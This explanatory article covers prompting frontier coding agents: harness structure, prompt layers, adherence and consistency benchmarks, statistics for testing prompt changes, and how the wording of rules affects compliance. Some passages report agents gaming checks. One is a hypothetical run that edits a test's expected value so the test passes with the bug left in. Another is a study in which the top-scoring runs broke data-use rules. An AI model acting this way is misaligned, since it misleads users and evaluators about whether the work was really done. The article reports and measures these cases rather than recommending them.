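# Prompting frontier models for agentic coding: instruction adherence, planning and predictable multi-step behaviour

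## How a prompt reaches a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read, edit and run code until it ends its turn. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Prompting an agent means writing the text that the model receives as it works. The user, who describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a failing test, usually writes only a small part of that text.

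The program around the model is called the harness. It assembles the text the model reads, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding harnesses and define an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, which runs shell commands. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Both run the same basic cycle, and most of the additional code in the large systems is for safety, user interfaces and extensions. Mini-SWE-Agent's reported score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, is above 74%. This is in the same range as the far larger systems, though the scores come from different models and dates.

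### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the cycle. Suppose a user types "The test test_leap_year fails. Fix it." The harness then calls the model four times.

1. The harness sends the user's message together with its standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns some reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a function. Here the request is to print the file dates.py.
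2. The harness prints the file and adds the contents to the prompt. The model now has the faulty code in front of it and returns a second tool call, with an edit.
3. The harness applies the edit and adds the outcome. The model requests a test run.
4. The harness runs the test and adds the output. This time the model returns no tool call, only a message: it has corrected the leap-year rule and the test passes.

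A message without a tool call ends the turn and returns control to the user. A turn therefore covers everything between one user message and the next, which can include hundreds of tool calls in a long job. The loop does not check that the final message is true or that it reports finished work, so a turn can also end with a question.

Codex keeps no record of the conversation on OpenAI's servers between these calls, so each request includes the whole history. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the server reuse computation for the unchanged text, a technique known as prompt caching. To keep the cache usable, Codex avoids editing earlier text. When a user changes the agent's permissions partway through a conversation, the harness appends a message with the new permissions and leaves the old message in place, so the model receives both.

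The history also has to fit in the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that one call can handle, including the output. When the history nears a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction.

### What the model receives, and who writes it

By the fourth call in the example, the user's two short sentences are mixed in with material from many sources. The table lists the usual layers. Products differ in the details, and a small harness may have only a few layers.

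| Layer | Who writes it | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness maker, or a developer who builds a harness of their own | At every call |
| Tool definitions | The harness maker, plus the makers of any external tools the user has connected | At every call, or on request where the harness defers them |
| Permissions and environment | The harness, from the user's settings: writable folders, working directory, when to ask for approval | At every call |
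| Project instruction file (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) | The team that owns the repository | Usually from the first call |
| Skills | The team, the user or an outside author | In full only when a task calls for them |
| Memory | The agent, during earlier sessions | When the harness loads it |
| User messages | The user | From the moment the user sends them |
| Tool results | Files, programs and websites | From the call after the action |
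| Earlier reasoning and tool calls | The model | From the call after it produced them |

These layers differ in priority. In OpenAI's interface each message has a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant (the model's own output). According to Bolin, the server starts a Codex prompt with its own system message, the tool definitions and the model-specific instructions. A developer message about permissions follows, then any developer instructions from the user's configuration file. Codex then adds instructions it gathers from several sources, ordered from least to most specific, and a short note on the working directory. The user's request comes last. The gathered instructions have the user role, so a team's standing rules have the same rank as the request.

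Codex receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted copy of the original. It sends both back with the next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts the copy so the model can build on its earlier reasoning. Neither the user nor the harness can read the original.

Different parts of a prompt are often written by people who do not know of one another, and nobody reads the assembled prompt before the model does. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports that its staff found conflicting instructions in transcripts of their own work with Claude Code. The system prompt, the skills and the user's request clashed, so a single request could contain one instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and another to add no comments. Anthropic says the model can generally work out what the user meant, but has to think harder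 to do so.

### Why small errors spread

In a chat, a person reads each answer before writing the next message, so one correction is usually enough to fix a mistake. An agent's mistake becomes part of the prompt for its next step, so it can lead to further mistakes even when each step is sensible given the prompt at that moment. If the repository in the example has two files named dates.py and the model opens the wrong one, it edits the wrong function, the test fails again, and the model starts looking for a second bug that does not exist.

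If an agent takes each step correctly with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps without an error in about 37% of runs, and at 99.9% this rises to about 90%.

The calculation is too pessimistic for errors that a tool reports. Agents repair many of these, because a compiler error or a failing test enters the prompt and the model tries again. The calculation is about right for errors that no tool reports, which can include departures from instructions. If the team's instruction file requires a formatting check after each edit and the agent skips it, the test still passes and no later result reveals the omission.

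The user typically sees the outcome after the files have already changed. Some harnesses let the user intervene earlier by pausing for approval before a risky command, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a way to send corrections while the model is still working. Others add automatic checks. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands, an open-source harness, checks for five signs that an agent is stuck, such as repeating the same action with the same result. They also found that another harness, Hermes, can prevent the model from stopping until it has verified its work.

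### What text controls and what settings control

Most current coding agents run on reasoning models, which are trained to produce intermediate thinking before they answer or act. How much they think depends partly on reasoning effort, a setting that is separate from the wording of the prompt. Developers set it in the API (the interface through which programs call the model).

The setting has a different name and scale at each company. OpenAI offers five levels for GPT-6.1 Sol: low, medium, high, xhigh and max, with medium as the default. Google's *Thinking* lists a thinking level of low, medium or high for Gemini 4 Argon, also with medium as the default. For two newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list an additional extra-high level, with high as the default. A test result that gives the level without the model is hard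 to interpret, because "high" is the top level on Argon, the default on Neon and the middle level on GPT-6.1 Sol.

With what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, the model decides when and how much to think based on an effort parameter and the difficulty of the request. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, developers cannot turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. The effort level guides how deeply the model thinks but does not fix the number of tokens, so a developer who needs a firm ceiling has to set a separate limit on total output. The model stops at that limit even if it has not finished.

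Text controls most of the rest, including whether the agent should continue without asking, when it should hand work to another agent, how much it should test and what its report should contain. Text can also influence thinking. For example, Anthropic suggests asking the model to reflect on tool results before its next action, and to choose an approach and stick to it. Because the effort level affects thinking too, anyone who changes it and the wording at the same time will not know which made the difference.

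The limits of text are clearest with permissions. Codex's prompt specifies which folders the model may write to, and a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, blocks writes elsewhere whatever the model does. Bolin adds that this sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from outside servers have to supply their own protection. Barbaste and colleagues compared April and July 2026 versions of eight harnesses and saw rules of behaviour moving from the prompt into configuration.

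Developers used to lower the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of each next token, for steadier output. OpenAI now tells developers to remove it from GPT-6 requests whenever reasoning is on, and Google deprecated it for the Gemini API in July 2026. Raising the effort setting is not a substitute for lowering temperature. Google warns that model behaviour is non-deterministic and that a model may answer some requests without thinking even when thinking is on.

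### Task success, adherence and consistency

A developer who wants a "better" prompt may want the task solved, the instructions followed or the same behaviour every time. Suppose the instruction file in the example sets three constraints: do not touch the tests folder, run the formatter after each edit, and add a line to the changelog. In one run, the agent corrects the leap-year function, leaves the tests folder alone and updates the changelog, but does not run the formatter. The test passes, so the task counts as solved, but the agent has satisfied only two of the three constraints. Adherence is the share of applicable constraints that the agent satisfies, regardless of whether the code works.

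In another run, the agent changes the expected value inside the test. A scorer that checks only the test result records a success, although the agent broke the first rule and left the bug in place. In yet another run, the agent stops to ask whether 1900 should count as a leap year, which breaks no rule but leaves the bug unfixed. If the same prompt produces all of these runs on different days, the agent is inconsistent, and averaging the runs hides that. Consistency isn't valuable by itself, though, since an agent that edits the test every time is also consistent.

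People often use evidence about one of these properties as evidence about another. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software automatically improved a harness until it reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. An ablation, which removes or changes one part and keeps the rest fixed, traced the gain to the tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the stages of the loop). The system prompt alone brought no improvement. This is a good reason to doubt that better wording will solve many more GitHub issues. It leaves open whether wording affects what an agent does with the formatter, the changelog or the tests folder, because the benchmark does not score that.

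### Where the guidance comes from

Published advice on prompting coding agents comes from model developers, harness makers and academic researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both develop models and make harnesses. They can test on their own models before release and observe a great deal of real use, but they seldom publish the tests behind their advice. In a typical case, Anthropic reports in its post on context engineering that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The post does not describe those evaluations or give a score, so outsiders cannot check the result.

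Academic work is easier to check, but it is narrower and ages quickly. Barbaste and colleagues describe how harnesses work without measuring which works best, and they base their account of Claude Code on a source snapshot from March 2026. The model tested in an experiment may also be out of use by the time a reader wants to apply the result.

Developers have responded to the pace by writing guides for individual models. Anthropic keeps a general guide and nine more specific ones, including those for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Where the general guide names a model, Anthropic asks readers to treat the advice as measured on that model and to test it before using it on another. OpenAI covers the GPT-6 family on one page, but bases its suggested prompts on behaviour observed in GPT-6 Astra and gives the same warning.

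Google's release notes mention developer's guides for Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and its Gemini API notes refer Gemini 4 Argon users to *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*. Guides in this series cover more than prompting. The *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, for example, covers new features, the model's place in the family, migration and a quickstart. In its advice on changing versions, Google says it expects most applications to need few changes, but that the necessary prompt adjustments are hard to predict without testing.

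Developers do not always choose when to do that testing. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026 and deprecated it on October 8. Since then, Google has routed requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a prompt that a team tuned in September may now run on a different model even if the team has changed nothing.

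## Measuring adherence and predictability

Measuring adherence takes more effort than running the tests at the end of a task, because evaluators have to list the constraints that apply at each point in a session and check whether the agent followed each one. To measure consistency, they also have to run the same task repeatedly, which multiplies the compute required.

### Two scores for adherence

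The constraint-level score is the average share of constraints that the agent met. The all-constraints score is the share of turns in which it met every one. If the agent met *m*ᵢ of the *c*ᵢ constraints that applied in turn *i*, then over *N* turns:

constraint-level score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*m*ᵢ / *c*ᵢ)

all-constraints score = (1/*N*) × (number of turns in which *m*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ)

Researchers usually abbreviate these as CSR (constraint success rate) and ISR (instruction success rate). When the agent in the leap-year example fixes the bug but skips the formatter, the turn adds two thirds to the CSR sum and nothing to the ISR count. Some benchmarks score whole tasks instead of turns. Others pool all the constraints before dividing, which gives more weight to turns with more constraints. If an agent meets 2 of 2 constraints in one turn and 9 of 18 in the next, the average by turn is 75% and the pooled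 figure is 55%.

The per-constraint and all-constraints scores diverge quickly as the number of constraints grows. An agent that meets each of 13 constraints 95% of the time, independently, meets all 13 in about 51% of turns (0.95¹³). At 80% per constraint, it meets all of them in about 5% of turns. Failures tend to cluster in difficult turns, so actual all-constraints scores are usually higher than this calculation predicts.

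A team whose reviewers can easily add a missing changelog line may care more about the constraint-level score. If one broken rule is enough to reject a change, the all-constraints score is the relevant one. That score depends heavily on the number of constraints, so all-constraints scores from different benchmarks are not comparable.

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) was an early benchmark to score agents on both the share of constraints they met and the share of instructions they followed perfectly. It tested single responses to 707 long instructions, which averaged 11.9 constraints each. No model scored above 59.8% on constraints or 27.2% on whole instructions. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, are now several generations old.

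### Adherence over a long session

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 software projects, in each of which a user sends about seven successive requests. Each project starts with a policy file, such as CLAUDE.md, containing up to eight standing rules. Each request can add or replace up to two rules, and a rule stays in force until a later request replaces it. A project with seven requests therefore has at most 22 different rules. On average, 13 rules apply per turn and 91 per project, counting a rule again in every turn where it applies.

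The rules cover content, language, quantity, style, the file environment and workflow. For example, one rule requires exactly four comment lines in every code file, another requires a backup before each edit to an existing file, and a third requires every response to end with "meow~".

Scripts check mechanical constraints such as keywords and exact counts. A judge agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in Claude Code, checks the rest by examining the tested agent's actions, its final message and the project folder. On a sample of 400 constraints, the results of both methods matched human reviewers' judgments about 92% of the time. A second judge agent checks the finished project against a list of about 16 functional requirements.

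The table gives the results for all 11 models in Claude Code, as percentages.

| Model | Constraint-level, all turns | Turns 1–2 | Turns 9–10 | All-constraints, all turns | Turns 1–2 | Turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 76.1 | 12.7 | 27.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 8.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.5 | 81.3 | 72.2 | 8.9 | 19.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.7 | 79.6 | 67.7 | 6.4 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
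| Kimi-K2.6 | 73.2 | 80.7 | 62.5 | 7.8 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 81.6 | 58.2 | 11.1 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 | 76.4 | 59.6 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68.8 | 73.3 | 65.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 66.9 | 75.6 | 57.6 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.7 | 72.4 | 49.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.6 | 68.3 | 50.5 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

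Every model scores lower as the session goes on, but the size of the drop varies widely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro start within a point of each other on the constraint-level score and finish 18 points apart.

The benchmark design makes the cause of the decline hard to identify. Rules accumulate, so an agent must meet more of them in turn 9 than in turn 1, and its all-constraints score would fall even if it met each rule as often as before. Only the longer projects reach turns 9 and 10, so the tasks also differ somewhat between columns.

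*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of constraints and the number of turns independently in ordinary chat. Conversation length had no detectable effect between four and ten turns, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. With three constraints instead of one, however, most models' pass rates fell to about a third of their earlier level. This suggests that the decline in coding sessions comes more from the growing number of rules than from forgetting. The evidence is not conclusive, because the study supplied the earlier replies ready-made and scored only the last one. In a coding session, an agent's own earlier mistakes remain in the files and in the prompt.

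Agents scored nearly perfectly on file encoding and file location. They did much worse on quantities, on coordinating several steps, and on naming and programming style across a project. Wen and colleagues attribute this to agents losing track of the overall state of the project. Part of the gap may arise simply because one wrong name breaks a naming rule for the whole project. An agent that names each function correctly 99% of the time would get every name right in only about 67% of projects with 40 functions.

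Agents also followed a constraint less often when it replaced an earlier one than when it was newly added. Wen and colleagues suggest that the old version interferes with the new one. This fits how harnesses build prompts, since the old request stays in the history, along with files written under the old rule. Telling the agent that the new rule replaces the old one may help, but this needs testing.

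Adherence to rules in the policy file declined less over successive turns than adherence to rules in the user's requests. The comparison is uneven because policy-file rules never change during a project. In a smaller test on 30 projects, the researchers moved the policy-file rules to the system prompt or the first user message, and agents typically followed them best in the policy file.

Delivering working software was easier than meeting every constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 delivered every required function in 37.0% of projects but met every constraint in only 8.7% of turns, even though the functional checklist is slightly longer. The gap was small for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 14.0% of projects against 11.1% of turns. Gemini met a smaller share of individual functional requirements (66.5%) than of individual constraints (71.0%), so constraints are not harder in every respect.

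### Adherence across harnesses

The harness affects these scores too. When Wen and colleagues moved GLM-5.2 from Claude Code to OpenCode, the model's all-constraints score fell from 12.7% to 6.7%.

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks in Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Its 7,098 checks, about 33 per task, cover the whole prompt, including the system prompt, tool definitions, project files, skills, memory and reminders that the harness inserts. Some rules apply only in certain situations, so the scores leave out any check that a run never triggered.

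Constraint-level scores ranged only from 79.8% to 85.6%. All-constraints scores ranged from 9.7% for Doubao-Seed-1.8 to 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. If failures were independent, an agent that passed 85.6% of 33 checks would pass all of them in fewer than 1% of tasks, so the actual 28.1% shows that failures are strongly concentrated in particular tasks.

The two scores can rank harnesses in opposite orders. Gemini 3 Pro passed 89.7% of individual checks in Droid and 80.9% in Claude Code, but it completed 12.0% of tasks perfectly in Droid and 14.8% in Claude Code.

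Models did well on constraints from memory and much worse on those from skills. On the skill checks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an all-constraints score of 58.5% and MiniMax-M2.1 had 12.3%. Most models scored lower in longer interactions, though Claude Opus 4.5 did not.

Ding and colleagues also took tasks in which four models had failed some checks, added the failures to the user's request as explicit constraints, and ran the tasks again. All-constraints scores rose by 7 to 17 points. Because the tasks were chosen for their failures, scores would probably have risen somewhat on a second attempt even without feedback, so the feedback may account for only part of the gain.

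### How far to trust the benchmarks

Language models wrote most of the constraints in both benchmarks. For MTAC-IFBench, the researchers told Seed-2.0-Pro to write rules that a coding agent would probably break if it weren't told about them. They also balanced the categories of rule, so unusual ones appear more often than in a real repository. These choices make MTAC-IFBench a stress test, so a low score doesn't mean that an agent will ignore a quarter of a short, sensible instruction file.

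Adherence scores can also be inflated, because an agent may satisfy a rule by doing what it would have done anyway. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by running tasks with the rule removed to see what agents did by default. It then scored 12 models on 60 coding tasks, with three rounds per task. Overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, but every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that go against the default behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest overall accuracy, fell from 85.9% to 78.6%. The gap differs between models, so it does not cancel out when their overall scores are compared. The study could not reliably separate models in adjacent ranks.

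Judges are another source of error. Xu and colleagues found that replacing one judge model with another shifted a model's score by 5 to 9 points, while rankings barely changed. In OctoBench, Claude Opus 4.5's all-constraints score was 25.9% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and 31.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge. All-constraints scores are especially sensitive to judge errors, because wrongly failing one constraint fails the whole turn. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of met constraints, an agent that met all 13 constraints in every turn would score about 67%.

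Some of the researchers work for companies whose models are in the comparison. MTAC-IFBench has authors at Zhipu AI, which makes the top-ranked GLM-5.2, and OctoBench has authors at MiniMax, whose M2.1 came second. These ties are a reason to want independent replication, though they do not show bias. Seed-2.0-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were used to build or judge MTAC-IFBench but gained no obvious advantage, coming ninth and fourth respectively.

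None of these benchmarks includes Claude Opus 5.5, a Claude Fable model or GPT-6. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on these newer models. It ran seven models five times each on 100 difficult engineering tasks, with a prompt telling the agent not to modify existing tests. On 14 of the tasks, a run scores zero if it fails a gate, such as leaving the repository's tests untouched or keeping them passing. Claude Opus 5.5 failed a gate in 11 of its 70 runs on those tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each did so in 12. Some of these failures may come from broken code and involve no rule violation. The gates also cover very few rules, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same models would follow a long instruction file.

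### Scoring consistency across runs

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score for customer-service agents called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks, and it suits users who need the agent to work every time. The older pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, which suits users who can generate several solutions and pick one that works.

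If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs on a task, the estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks five times each.

| Task | Successes in 5 runs | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^5 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the leap-year bug | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
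| Add a date format | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Replace the date library | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

For the second task, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of its five runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.60. The agent succeeds in 73% of single attempts but is fully reliable on only one task in three.

"Success" can mean any outcome that a scorer can check. A team that cares about adherence can count a run as a success only if the code works and the agent met every constraint.

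In the original experiments, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be about 2%. The actual figure was higher because GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

Later studies show the same pattern for coding agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each configuration ten times. For comparison, *cua-speedrun* (2026) includes five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks at low reasoning effort. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, only tasks with full credit count as solved.

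| Agent and source | Single run | At least 1 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 |
| DeepSWE-preview (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Vrdoljak and colleagues) | 26.6 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Vrdoljak and colleagues) | 23.4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Vrdoljak and colleagues) | 8.6 | 25 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, computer use (*cua-speedrun*) | 87.2 | 88 | 84 |

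GPT-6 Astra was almost perfectly consistent on the computer tasks but much less consistent on the engineering tasks, which the researchers had selected for difficulty. Consistency therefore depends on how close a task is to the limit of the agent's ability. Claude Opus 5.5 had more engineering tasks that it solved at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had more that it solved on every attempt, so the better choice depends on whether the user can check several attempts.

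### How much identical runs differ

In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, single-run scores for the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which should in theory make runs identical. Servers process requests in changing batches and on different hardware, and the resulting small rounding differences can change which token has the highest probability.

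A single different token can change the rest of a run. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens while working on an issue in Django, a web framework. It then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

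*WatchPoint* (2026) gives an estimate of how often results change between effectively identical runs. It compared a coding agent with and without a simulated user who commented on failed attempts. The user appeared only after a first attempt had failed, so the setup for first attempts was effectively identical in both conditions. Even at temperature 0, the first-attempt result switched between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) for one model and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for another.

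Average scores can hide variation between runs, because tasks that switch from pass to fail offset tasks that switch the other way. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times and found a mean overall score of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Yet 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest average of the seven models over the 100 tasks, but its scores on individual tasks varied the most.

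Smaller models may vary more from run to run. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports three runs of each GPT-5.6 model on web applications that change over ten successive requests. The largest model, Sol, scored 0.622 with a standard deviation of 0.007, and the smallest, Luna, scored 0.277 with a standard deviation of 0.043. With only three runs per model, these standard deviations are rough estimates.

An agent can also be consistent in one respect but not another. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) measured how much the number of steps, the commands and the final code changes varied between runs of the same task, and found almost no relationship between the three kinds of variation. The Claude model tested took a similar number of steps each time but wrote quite different fixes. Gemini's fixes were more alike, partly because it repeated the same commands in loops. A team that wants predictable behaviour therefore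 has to decide which aspects of the agent's behaviour need to be consistent.

### Testing a prompt change

Suppose a team adds a sentence to its system prompt and wants to know whether it helps. The team runs the agent on the same 100 tasks, once with each prompt, and changes nothing else. The agent solves 70 tasks with the old prompt and 75 with the new one.

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
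|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 60 | 10 |
| **Old prompt fails** | 15 | 15 |

The 75 tasks with the same result under both prompts do not favour either one. Of the other 25, 15 pass only with the new prompt and 10 pass only with the old one. If the new sentence had no effect, each of these tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.42 in a two-sided sign test). The team therefore has no good evidence that the sentence helped. With 25 changed tasks, the split would have to reach 18 to 7 for *p* to fall below 0.05.

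The *WatchPoint* figures suggest that about 12 of 100 tasks might change their result between two runs of the same prompt. Reading through the 15 gains and finding a convincing explanation for each is therefore a poor substitute for the test.

A larger set of tasks helps, but it may have to include hundreds. With 500 tasks and the same proportions, the new prompt would gain 75 and lose 50, and *p* would be about 0.03. The team would need nearly 800 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size at the usual 5% threshold.

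Repeated runs also reduce the noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison of two agent configurations on five tasks. One configuration led by 0.054, mostly because of a 0.300 advantage on a single task. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times. The overall lead shrank to 0.0035, and the advantage on the single task disappeared.

Jarmak averaged the three runs for each task and then compared the two configurations task by task, which left five observations. Treating the runs as 15 separate observations would have exaggerated the evidence, because repeating one task reveals little about how the configurations perform on others. Comparing results task by task also removes the variation in task difficulty, so a real difference between the configurations is easier to see.

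The comparison is valid only if nothing but the prompt changes. Jarmak's list of things to hold fixed includes the model version, decoding settings, repository revision, tools, permissions, harness and evaluator. If the provider does not offer a fixed model version, the team should at least record the dates of the runs. Running both prompts during the same period, in alternating order, keeps an unannounced model update from affecting only one of them.

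The number of runs a team needs depends on the smallest improvement that would matter to it, which it should choose before seeing any results. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 2 full runs of the benchmark per agent, a 2-point gain takes 9, and a 1-point gain takes 36. Jarmak recommends three runs per configuration as a practical minimum.

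Three runs can still be far too few for a single task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) ran six combinations of agent and open-weight model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results varied more between identical runs than average results varied between the six combinations. When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

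The experiment also shows why a prompt test should record adherence alongside the main score. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, including the seven runs with the highest scores. A team that kept whichever prompt produced the best predictions could therefore select for rule-breaking.

When the team tests a new rule, it should also run the tasks without it, as Huang and colleagues did. If the agent runs the formatter in 90% of sessions with the rule and 88% without it, the rule has had little effect. The team should count each session as one observation, since constraints within a session often fail together.

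Testing many prompt wordings makes a false positive more likely. If a team tests ten new wordings that have no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level, assuming the tests are independent. The team can guard against this by retesting the best-performing wording on tasks that were not used to select it.

A result of "no difference" needs the same care. Anthropic's report on shortening Claude Code's system prompt omits the number of tasks and runs, so a reader cannot tell whether the evaluations would have detected a one-point loss or only a ten-point loss.

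## Wording, conflicting instructions and precedence

How much a rule's wording matters depends heavily on the model. In a November 2026 experiment that tested four wordings of one rule, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 followed the rule varied by up to 54 percentage points, compared with at most 14 points for Claude Opus 5. Even a well-worded rule can fail when another instruction contradicts it.

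### Literal reading

Some recent models follow instructions literally. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* and *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* warn that the model does not extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that the user did not make, particularly at lower effort levels. If a user asks for a docstring on the leap-year function in dates.py, the agent may leave the file's other functions unchanged. Anthropic recommends stating the scope, as in "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one." OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* likewise says that the model interprets prompts literally and thoroughly.

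The choice of verb matters for the same reason. Anthropic contrasts "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", which may produce only suggestions, with "Change this function to improve its performance", which produces edits. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI offers a system prompt that tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as requests to do the work. This applies to every user, so someone who wanted only suggestions may get edits.

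An old prompt can also have a different effect when a model reads it literally. According to Anthropic, if a code-review prompt contains the line "only report high-severity issues", Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 may investigate the code as thoroughly as before and find the same bugs, but leave out those they consider less severe. Precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, typically rises. Recall, the share of real bugs that the model reports, can fall even if the model is better at finding bugs. Anthropic suggests asking for every finding with a confidence level and a severity, and filtering the findings in a separate step. A team that wants a single step should specify which bugs to report, for example any that could cause incorrect behaviour, a test failure or a misleading result.

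Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends one brief instruction over a list of every case. This is compatible with the advice above if the brief instruction is broad. For example, "keep everything you write short" applies to code comments, which "keep pull-request descriptions short" does not cover. Anthropic and OpenAI base all of this advice on their own observations and give no figures.

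### Reasons and conditions

Anthropic recommends explaining why a rule exists. It considers "NEVER use ellipses" less effective than an instruction explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and cannot pronounce ellipses. Claude can generalise from the explanation, so it might also avoid other symbols that make no sense when spoken. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic extends the advice to whole tasks and suggests telling the model what the larger project is, who it is for and what the result will enable.

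In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared different wordings of one rule, including one that gave a reason for it. They added the rule to the end of the existing instruction file in 86 tasks from 10 repositories. It required the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function that the agent added or modified. Each agent attempted each task three times with each wording, and a session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment. The table shows the percentage of compliant sessions, averaged over tasks.

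| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment…" | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Direct, with a reason: "…because our code-audit system uses this marker…" | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Conditional: "If you add or modify a Python function…" | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify a Python function without…" | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

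Adding the audit explanation to the rule made no difference to adherence on Opus 5, lowered it by 22 points on Sonnet 5 and raised it by 14 points on gpt-oss-120b. This test is narrower than Anthropic's advice calls for, because it measured only whether agents followed the rule as written. Anthropic's text-to-speech explanation helps a model with cases that the rule does not mention, and the audit explanation does not.

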